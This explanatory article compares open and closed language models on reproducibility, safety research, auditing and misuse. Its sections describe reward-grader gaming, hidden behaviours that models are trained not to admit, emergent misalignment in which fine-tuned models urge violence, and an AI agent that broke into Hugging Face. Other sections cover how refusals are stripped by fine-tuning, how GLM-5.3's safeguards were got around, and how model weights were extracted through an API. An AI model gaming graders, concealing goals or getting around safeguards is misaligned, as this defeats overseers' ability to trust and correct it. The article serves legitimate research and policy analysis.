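Open weights don't help researchers repeat a score if the developer tested a different model. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

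LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental model often gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. It then added the public version of Maverick, which ranked about 32nd.

LMArena's ranking was partly at fault because it let developers test models privately before choosing which results to publish. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. Because Maverick's weights were public, LMArena could test the released model without relying on Meta to supply it. Outsiders never got the experimental version's weights, so they can't study what Meta changed to make it so popular.

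### Training the model again

Meta did not release LLaMA-65B's training data or training code, and its published description leaves out details that anyone training the model again would need. Touvron and colleagues wrote that they used five collections of web pages from 2017 to 2020, but not which five. They trained a classifier to recognise pages like those that Wikipedia cites as references and discarded the rest, but didn't release the classifier. They also filtered program code by line length and by the proportion of letters and digits, without giving the limits.

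In April 2023 Together AI and several research groups tried to rebuild the data from this description. Their data set, RedPajama, has about 1.2 trillion tokens. Multiplying each source's share of Meta's training text by 1.4 trillion and dividing by the number of passes gives an estimate of that source's size. The estimate for CommonCrawl is about 853 billion tokens, close to RedPajama's 878 billion. The estimate for GitHub is 98 billion, but RedPajama has only 59 billion, so the rebuilders probably filtered the code differently. They later had to withdraw the books because of copyright complaints about Books3, so the full data set is no longer available from its original source.

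Together AI also trained models with up to 7 billion weights on RedPajama. These models used the design of EleutherAI's Pythia models, so they were more a test of the data than a reproduction of LLaMA. Whether the 7B model matched LLaMA-7B depends on the test program. In Hugging Face's MMLU comparison, the RedPajama model scored 34.0% and LLaMA-7B 34.2% with the old Harness. With the original MMLU code, LLaMA-7B scored 35.1% and the RedPajama model 26.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

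OpenLLaMA came closer to a real reconstruction. Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu at Berkeley used LLaMA's design and training settings with the RedPajama data, and trained models of 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. They reported scores comparable to the original LLaMA models' on most of the tasks they tried. The models still differed in other ways. For example, OpenLLaMA's first tokenizer merged repeated spaces, which made the models that used it a poor choice for writing code. The project never attempted a 65B model. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, repeating Meta's final training run for that size would cost around $2 million.

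Developers of fully open models release the details that these projects had to guess. EleutherAI's Pythia, released in 2023, is a family of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Each comes with 154 checkpoints, and researchers can reconstruct exactly which text it was trained on at every step. In 2025, van der Wal and colleagues used this material to retrain five small Pythia models, with up to 410 million weights, nine times each from different random starting points. Most runs developed in much the same way, but a few went clearly wrong. So if someone follows a correct recipe and gets a worse model, the cause may have been bad luck.

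Ai2 released OLMo in February 2024 with its data, code, training logs and checkpoints. The institute trained the 7B model twice, once on AMD chips and once on Nvidia chips, and the two versions scored almost the same after 2 trillion tokens. Retraining can't be expected to match much more than the scores, because small rounding differences build up over hundreds of thousands of updates and leave the two versions with different weights. A finding about one particular weight may therefore not carry over from one version to the other.

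The closest fully open counterpart to LLaMA-65B is K2-65B, which the LLM360 project released in 2024. Like LLaMA-65B, it has 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its developers reported that it scored higher than LLaMA-65B. They published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can study how a model of this size acquires its abilities. But K2-65B was trained on a different mixture of text, so the findings may not hold for LLaMA-65B.

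## Using open models to study closed ones

A researcher who wants to know whether a model in public use is safe can sometimes download it. If the model is closed, the researcher can study a similar open model or test the closed one through its API. How much an experiment proves depends heavily on which of these methods the researcher uses.

### When the model in use is open

The Chinese company Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM models, so anyone can test them or repeat someone else's test, and the results apply to every unmodified copy. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, though significantly weaker ones than the best closed American models.

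A finding about a model's weights may not apply to a service that a company builds on the model. The weights determine how text becomes logits. A company's hidden instructions are text that its program puts before the user's question, and they are not stored in the weight files. A filter is a separate program, often another model, that reads the question or the answer and can block it. Search tools add text that the model would not otherwise see.

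Suppose a model answers 10 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a company's filter blocks nine of those ten answers. Someone testing the weights would measure a failure rate of 10%, and a customer would measure 1%. The customer couldn't tell this service from one with a safer model and no filter, but this service's failure rate would rise to 10% if people learned to get around the filter.

Published comparisons sometimes rank deployed systems alongside bare models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that two closed models in its ranking, Fable 5 and Sol, were scored as deployed systems with fallbacks, which presumably means that another model can take over some requests. The open models they compete with are usually just weights. Mozilla also found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls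 for. So even when the deployed model is open, outsiders usually can't trace a fault to the training text that caused it.

### What an API can prove

A researcher with only API access can prove that a system can do something, as others did by extracting whole books from commercial models. Proving that it never does something is much harder. If 1,000 random test prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to prompts like those tested and to the version of the system running that day.

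An API can also reveal more about a model than its developer intends. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used only the outputs of closed models to work out their hidden dimensions and, for some, to recover the last layer. They also tested the method on six open models, including LLaMA-65B, where anyone can check the results against the actual model.

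The method depends on the last step of the computation, in which the model multiplies a list of activations by its output table to get the logits. A tiny model might have three tokens in its vocabulary and only two activations, a and b, at the end. If its three logits are a, b and a + b, the third will be the sum of the other two for every prompt. Someone who saw only the logits could work out that they were computed from two numbers.

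In LLaMA-65B, 8,192 activations produce 32,000 logits. Let W be the output table, let each column of H hold the final activations for one prompt, and let each column of Q hold the resulting logits. Then

Q = W H.

Because W has 8,192 columns, Q can have at most 8,192 nonzero singular values, however many prompts the researcher sends. With 10,000 prompts, the other 1,808 would be exactly zero, but rounding makes them very small instead. The program therefore looks for where the singular values drop most sharply from one to the next. For LLaMA-65B it returned 8,192, with a margin of 2.

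The largest error was on GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with a hidden dimension of 768, for which the method returned 757. Carlini and colleagues could inspect the model's weights, and they found that it effectively uses only 757 dimensions, which the method had measured correctly. On a closed model, they could not have distinguished this result from a mistake.

### Recovering the last layer

The logits also reveal the output table, though in a scrambled form. Breaking Q into U S Vᵀ gives

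U S = W G,

where G is an unknown 8,192 × 8,192 matrix. Outputs alone can't determine G. A model with the table WG would give identical logits if its activations were multiplied by the inverse of G.

Carlini and colleagues scored the result by using LLaMA-65B's true weights to find the unscrambling that gave the best match. The remaining root-mean-square error was 5 × 10⁻⁵ per weight. For random weights it is 2 × 10⁻², or 400 times as large. Choosing the best unscrambling makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, but it would bring a random table of this shape only about 14% closer to the true one. The recovered table has 262 million weights, 0.4% of the model.

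Commercial APIs did not return full lists of logits. OpenAI's gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. By adding a large bias B to an unlikely token i, a researcher could push it into the top five beside a reference token R. If y_i and y_R are the log-probabilities that come back, the difference between the original logits is

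z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

Each request compares four tokens with the reference. Finding the hidden dimension takes slightly more prompts than there are dimensions, and slightly more tokens than dimensions for each prompt. For a closed model the size of LLaMA-65B, this would take about 8,192² / 4, or 17 million, requests.

OpenAI let the researchers try the attack on five of its models. Finding the hidden dimension of its ada model, 1,024, cost about $1, and extracting the last layer cost $4. OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were right but asked the researchers not to publish those of two GPT-3.5 models. They didn't extract the last layers of those two models, which they estimated would cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

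Generalizing from LLaMA-65B to a closed model is unusually safe here, because the method relies on arithmetic that nearly all language models share. Even so, a company could disguise its model, as Carlini and colleagues showed by adding random numbers to GPT-2 Small's last step to make it appear to have 1,024 dimensions. The hidden dimension also reveals only a little about a model, since quite different models can share one, as LLaMA-65B and Llama 3.1 70B do. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover any layer but the last.

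### Emergent misalignment

Most safety questions don't involve such arithmetic, so it is less clear when a finding on one model will hold for another. Emergent misalignment is a good test of this because researchers have studied it in both closed and open models.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The researchers did not need the weights because OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service. When they asked the fine-tuned model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes suggested violence as a way to make money or argued for eradicating humanity. Versions trained on secure code did not do this. The effect also appeared in open models, most clearly in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

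The best-known figure, that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, comes from eight questions chosen to show interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

OpenAI's own researchers had access to GPT-4o's internals. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that had become most active. The feature with the strongest effect seemed to represent a toxic character. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed them.

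Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat that experiment on GPT-4o, but Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found something similar in open models. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, they report that a persona direction in the activations of Qwen2.5 models helps cause the effect. Different groups reached much the same explanation in models from different companies, which is better evidence that the mechanism is general than more experiments on Qwen alone would be.

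Open models also let researchers ask why such narrow training has such broad effects. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to give bad advice on one subject and stay the same on everything else if training includes an extra penalty. The general solution, in which the model's behavior changes on other subjects too, fits the training examples better and is more robust to disturbances, which would explain why ordinary training tends to find it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, to predict its alignment scores afterwards.

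### How often open models show the effect

The frequency of the effect transferred much less well than the explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained each on secure and on insecure code, with two random seeds, and had another model rate its completions of 240 sentences from 0 to 10:

| Open model | Weights | Drop in score, first seed | Drop in score, second seed |
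|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The drop is the difference between the versions trained on secure code and those trained on insecure code. The other seven models never showed a significant drop. Someone who had tested only a small open model could easily have concluded that GPT-4o was safe to fine-tune on this data.

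Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67. That calculation uses an outside estimate of 200 billion weights for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not published its size. Training data also matters. In an earlier study they cite, Qwen3-32B showed no effect from training on insecure code but gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice.

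The closest relative of LLaMA-65B in the table is Llama-3.1-70B, whose result depended on the seed. LLaMA-65B might behave differently, since it never had the safety training that insecure code seems to weaken. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial scores declined more.

They also saved copies of the open models during fine-tuning, which OpenAI's service did not let them do with GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment appeared. Across the seven runs that showed misalignment, stopping training early enough avoided it and kept an average of 93% of what the model had learned. With GPT-4o they could only lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

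### Checking the measurements

Other experiments on open models suggest that some of the published measurements were misleading. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the misalignment in GPT-4o. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and found that about 40 examples of safe advice reversed the resulting misalignment. The model then resisted further attempts to misalign it.

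The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. This doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, because the two studies used different models and data. But anyone claiming a quick cure should check that the harmful and harmless examples differ only in harmfulness.

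A single misalignment rate can also obscure how a model misbehaves. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways. They trained each of the 104 combinations only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance, since Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that a second seed can change the outcome substantially.

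It seems that researchers can use an open model to identify dangers worth looking for in closed ones, and to help explain those dangers. But failing to find a danger in an open model is poor evidence that a closed one is free of it.

### Looking for a hidden fault on purpose

Researchers studying emergent misalignment knew what they were looking for, but an auditor usually doesn't. To find out how well audits work, researchers train a model to have a fault, hide the fault from the auditors and see whether the auditors can find it.

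The best-known experiment used a closed model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit the quirks of the automatic graders used in its training, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had only an API, did not.

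The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and searching that data was one way to find the answer. Its failure might also have been bad luck, since it was the only team in the API group. Even so, the result is often cited as evidence for giving auditors the weights.

Later tests on open models had more mixed results. In 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each fine-tuned to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. They built the models from Llama 3.3 70B and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and collected the answers. Some interpretability tools worked well when tested separately but did not help the agent reach the right conclusion.

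The flattery tests on small Gemma models suggest the opposite, because GPT-6 Astra passed them only after it could see the models' attention patterns, but there were too few tests to be conclusive.

A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* avoids this problem by using Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly. One of the most reliable ways to get true answers was to leave out the formatting that marks a conversation, so that the model simply continued a text. This doesn't require looking at activations, but many chat services don't allow it because they add the formatting themselves.

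### The case for more than an API

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts. With prompts alone, they have to search for failures largely by trial and error. With the weights, they can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, and so find failures that random testing would miss. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether it still has a dangerous ability despite refusing to use it, or test the model separately from its filters.

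They argue that auditors also need information from outside the model, such as the training data and the company's internal test results and deployment details. Downloading the weights provides none of this. An auditor inside a closed company could therefore learn more about its product than the public can about an open one.

| Access | What it lets a researcher do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text from an API | Show that a system can produce something | Books extracted from commercial models |
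| Token probabilities | Measure how likely an output is, or infer part of the design | OpenAI's hidden dimensions |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Test how further training changes behaviour | Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o |
| Weights | Record and alter activations, and repeat the test later | The persona direction in Qwen2.5 |
| Weights and training data | Connect a behaviour to its source | The three successful audit teams |

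AuditBench's agent did best with prompts alone. This is a reason not to assume that today's interpretability tools will make an audit succeed. It is a weaker objection to the argument for access to weights, because an auditor with the weights can still send prompts and loses nothing except perhaps time.

None of this requires a company to publish its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their own analyses through an interface that returns activations or other results without releasing the weights. Auditors could also work on the company's premises, under legal obligations like those of financial auditors. These arrangements would address much, but not all, of a company's concern about leaks.

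Some companies have given outsiders supervised access. Axios reported in August 2026, in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Carlini and colleagues also had a form of supervised access, since OpenAI approved their attack and checked the answers.

The main drawback of studying closed models is that readers often have to take the results on trust. OpenAI confirmed the hidden dimensions of its GPT-3.5 models but did not allow their publication, so readers have to trust both the company and the researchers. A company can choose its auditors and decide what they may report, and a second group can't repeat the work without permission. With LLaMA-65B, anyone can check the hidden dimension of 8,192 in the model's files.

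### How close open models are to the frontier

Whether an open model makes a good stand-in depends partly on how far it is behind the best closed ones. Several groups have estimated the delay by asking how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score:

| Source | Date | Subject | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
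| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | December 2026 | Overall ability | About 3 months |

On 3 December, the best open model in Raschka's comparison was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The delay was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. A difference of a few weeks between two estimates may therefore reflect little more than their dates. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

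The delay in cybersecurity is longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3, by then available as an open-weight model, a score of 160. That is between the scores of closed models from March and April, 157 and 162. The leading closed models had reached 171. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar delay for slightly older models. It put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

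These figures may be too favourable to open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a delay of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers of open models may be tuning them to the public tests, or the questions may have ended up in their training data. Companies may also, as Raschka notes, have stronger unreleased models, which comparisons of public models can't include.

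For many safety questions, a model three to seven months behind is close enough. If a fault appears in Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would be reasonable to look for it in closed models of similar ability. But researchers rarely work with the weights of the best open models, because those models are too big for most groups' hardware. Much of the work on emergent misalignment and auditing used models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with a given frontier model within a year. A group that depends on such hardware may therefore be studying abilities that closed models had many months earlier.

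Models with similar test scores can also have very different safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test in which SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous tasks in the test. A researcher could learn a lot from GLM-5.2 about what a model of that ability can do, but very little about how well Claude's refusals hold up under pressure.

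## Misuse and the dispute over releasing weights

Anyone with LLaMA-65B's weights can alter the model and run it unmonitored, whether for research or for fraud. When the model leaked in March 2023, some people predicted a sharp rise in spam and fraud, while others predicted a sharp rise in useful research.

### The forecasts of 2023

gHacks' *Brace for impact* reported that Jeffrey Ladish, a security specialist concerned with AI risk, told people to get ready for "loads of personalized spam and phishing". CyberScoop judged that anyone could use LLaMA to produce spam or disinformation, but that adapting it for more harmful work would take a fair amount of technical skill.

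Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that the leak would cause a flood of disinformation. Within days of it, they argued that disinformation was already cheap to write and that the hard part was getting people to see and believe it. Simon Willison expected outsiders to build on language models quickly, as they had with the image generator Stable Diffusion after its release. He also listed romance scams, spam and fake news among the likely harms. Some advocates of open research thought the leak would push developers to establish safeguards, according to Fortune.

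On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about LLaMA's potential for "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment, and other wrongdoing". They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of the release, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023). Their example was a note asking someone for money while pretending to be their son, which ChatGPT refused to write but LLaMA, as a base model, wrote.

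The senators also argued that a developer can update and control a centralised model more effectively than an open one. Experts who spoke to VentureBeat called the letter a threat to open-source AI at a key moment. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told Meta's staff that the company remained committed to open science.

Useful research soon followed, as forecast. By the end of May 2023, university researchers had fine-tuned the 65B model on a single chip. It is much harder to check the forecast of harm.

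### What people did with Llama models

The best-documented cases of misuse involve smaller or later models than LLaMA-65B. In June 2023 the Washington Post described sexual chatbots built on LLaMA, including one that played out fantasies of rape and abuse. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion weights to gather and process military intelligence. Meta, whose terms forbid military use, called this unauthorised but had no way to stop it.

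The clearest match to the forecasts came in September 2025, when Recorded Future, a security company, reported that a Russian network of fake news sites called CopyCop was running its own uncensored models based on Llama 3 instead of relying on Western AI services. Because CopyCop ran the models itself, no AI company could cut off its access by closing an account.

Other well-known cases from 2023 involved no Llama model. WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals for writing fraudulent emails, was reportedly built on GPT-J, a much weaker open model from 2021. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found 1,140 fake Twitter accounts that appeared to post text from ChatGPT. So criminals had alternatives to Llama both before and after the leak, including closed models.

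Crime statistics don't settle the matter either. The FBI's internet crime centre received about 299,000 complaints of phishing and similar deception in 2023 and 193,000 in 2024, which doesn't suggest a surge. But the losses reported to it from all internet crime rose from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion over the same period. Most victims can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them, and many never file a complaint.

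The lack of reports about LLaMA-65B is weak evidence that nobody misused it. A company that hosts a closed model can search its logs for abuse and publish what it finds, but nobody has such logs for downloaded copies. Yang and Menczer found the accounts they studied because some had mistakenly posted ChatGPT's refusals, with phrases such as "as an AI language model". LLaMA-65B would rarely have produced such phrases. The lack of reports is better evidence against the most severe forecasts of misuse, because a large and sudden rise in fraud would have been visible whatever tool was used. Small or gradual harm could easily have gone unnoticed.

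### Copies that nobody can recall

Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it can't take them back. If a company finds a dangerous fault in a closed model, it can replace the model for every customer the same day. Meta sent takedown notices for LLaMA, but these couldn't remove the copies people had downloaded. This permanence also lets researchers repeat a 2023 test on LLaMA-65B today.

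Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies that support open weights concede in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

The other property is that anyone who has the weights can remove a model's trained refusals. Refusals come from a comparatively small amount of training at the end, which further training can undo. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the refusals of both Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that even harmless examples could weaken them somewhat. The same year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, who wrote the spam forecast, reported removing most refusals from Llama 2 70B Chat for less than $200. A closed model like GPT-3.5 is vulnerable too if its developer sells fine-tuning, but the developer can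 still inspect the training examples, filter the model's answers and close the customer's account.

LLaMA-65B was not trained to refuse requests, so the senators' complaint was about releasing a capable model without safeguards. For later chat models, the question is whether developers should take safeguards into account when deciding whether to publish, given that users can remove them.

### Marginal risk

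Showing that a criminal could use a model for some purpose isn't enough to show that releasing it did harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask about marginal risk, the harm a release adds compared with what people could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

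To estimate the marginal risk of open models, an analyst has to specify the threat, then work out how much of it exists without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst should then look for evidence that open models make the threat worse, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not done enough to show whether open models increase the risk.

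The baseline matters for phishing because a fraudster without LLaMA could write the email by hand or use another model. Either way, the message must still get past a spam filter and persuade someone to act. Making text easier to produce may add little if those later steps are the hard ones. The researchers reached a different conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made such images much easier to produce and good defences were lacking.

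The answer for a 2023 base model is therefore weak evidence about a 2026 model. LLaMA-65B mostly gave criminals text that they could get in other ways. A model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws can do work that previously required rare experts, so the second term in the formula is much lower relative to the first. But the marginal risk of releasing a particular model falls once someone else has published an equally capable one. Publishing LLaMA-65B for the first time today would add almost no risk, since far better models are free to download.

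The test also has a weakness when developers compare each new model only with the best open one. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that is 5% better at some dangerous task than the last, each release adds little, but the tenth model is 63% better than the original.

### The dispute of July 2026

The argument over open weights became much more heated in July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation (training a model on another model's output). Some officials reportedly wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

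The technology companies published their letter on 24 July. PPC Land counted 77 organisations behind it, and Microsoft's later copy lists more than 200. The companies argue that open weights increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They also say that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They want policymakers to avoid early restrictions and to treat unlawful distillation as a separate problem.

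Most of the signatories would gain from this. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that Nvidia organised the letter. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and many of the smaller companies build products on models they didn't have to train. OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models and signed only after people noticed their absence.

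Anthropic did not sign. In a statement on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to launch an attack are not legitimate American businesses. His main worry was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, a risk that does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights.

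Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chips sold to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei disagreed with the letter about who benefits from access, and thought it at least as likely that attackers would gain more than defenders. The main concern was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years. Amodei left this question to be settled by testing models before release, and conceded that the tests would have to be global to work, so China's government would have to agree to them.

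Anthropic sells closed models, has never released an open-weight one, and loses customers if cheap open models are good enough. Masnick reads its proposals as a ban on everything that makes open models good. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) cites a similar warning from David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. This criticism applies more to the distillation measures than to the testing, because Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, from testing.

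Anthropic had itself made a marginal-risk argument a month earlier. In June the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models through export controls, and the company switched both off worldwide because it couldn't enforce a rule about users' nationality on a shared service. It called the order disproportionate and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the same capability. The Next Web pointed out that the companies make much the same case for open weights in their letter.

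### The case for releasing in stages

Thinking Machines Lab took a position between the two in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026). The company accepts that open models spread expertise and make developers' choices visible, but calls indiscriminate release unsafe because nobody can reverse it. It proposes widening access step by step. A developer might begin with a monitored API, then offer fine-tuning on its own computers or give vetted defenders access, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. A model too risky to publish this year may be safe to publish later, once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find.

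The company had recently published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and describes how it decided to release them. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous someone could make them. The fine-tuning test matters most for open weights because it doesn't rely on refusals, which a user could remove. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. It calls such a finding important but not sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's ease of use and customisation could make harmful abilities easier to reach.

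Staged release suits the company's business, since it sells a hosted fine-tuning product called Tinker. The company admits that defenders need to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but that each group given access is another that could misuse it. The stages also have to be short, because a rival may publish an equally capable model within months.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai soon put a version of this into practice. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights for about two weeks so that it could finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that this seemed to be the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights. Z.ai's own tests compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations:

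| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws in code | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-building tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored 24.4% on ExploitBench. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), Z.ai rewarded the model in training for finding flaws but did not intend such a large gain in exploiting them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open models this capable would probably make cyberattacks considerably worse.

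Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have the same tools as large companies. For example, Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that after one of OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2. Z.ai also has a commercial reason to publish weights, since doing so attracts developers who may then pay for its subscriptions and API.

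The weights of GLM-5.3 were public by late September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic and found that simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes directly with GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the open-weight model most capable of hacking.

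The comparison with Claude probably understates the difference in practice. Besides training GLM-5.3 to refuse, Z.ai had described screening requests and monitoring the model's work, and neither safeguard comes with the downloaded weights.

### Did the predicted attacks come?

People could test the forecasts again with GLM-5.3, a far more capable model. In early October, more than a month after the release of its weights, Nathan Lambert wrote that little had changed, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's first Mythos model had leaked in April. "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, followed later that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (30 October 2026), Lambert stood by most of his argument but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

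Lambert still thinks an expensive change in how companies maintain software is more likely than a collapse of public infrastructure. One example is a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. The ability is serious, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site. Lambert builds open models, and Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects AI, signed the companies' letter.

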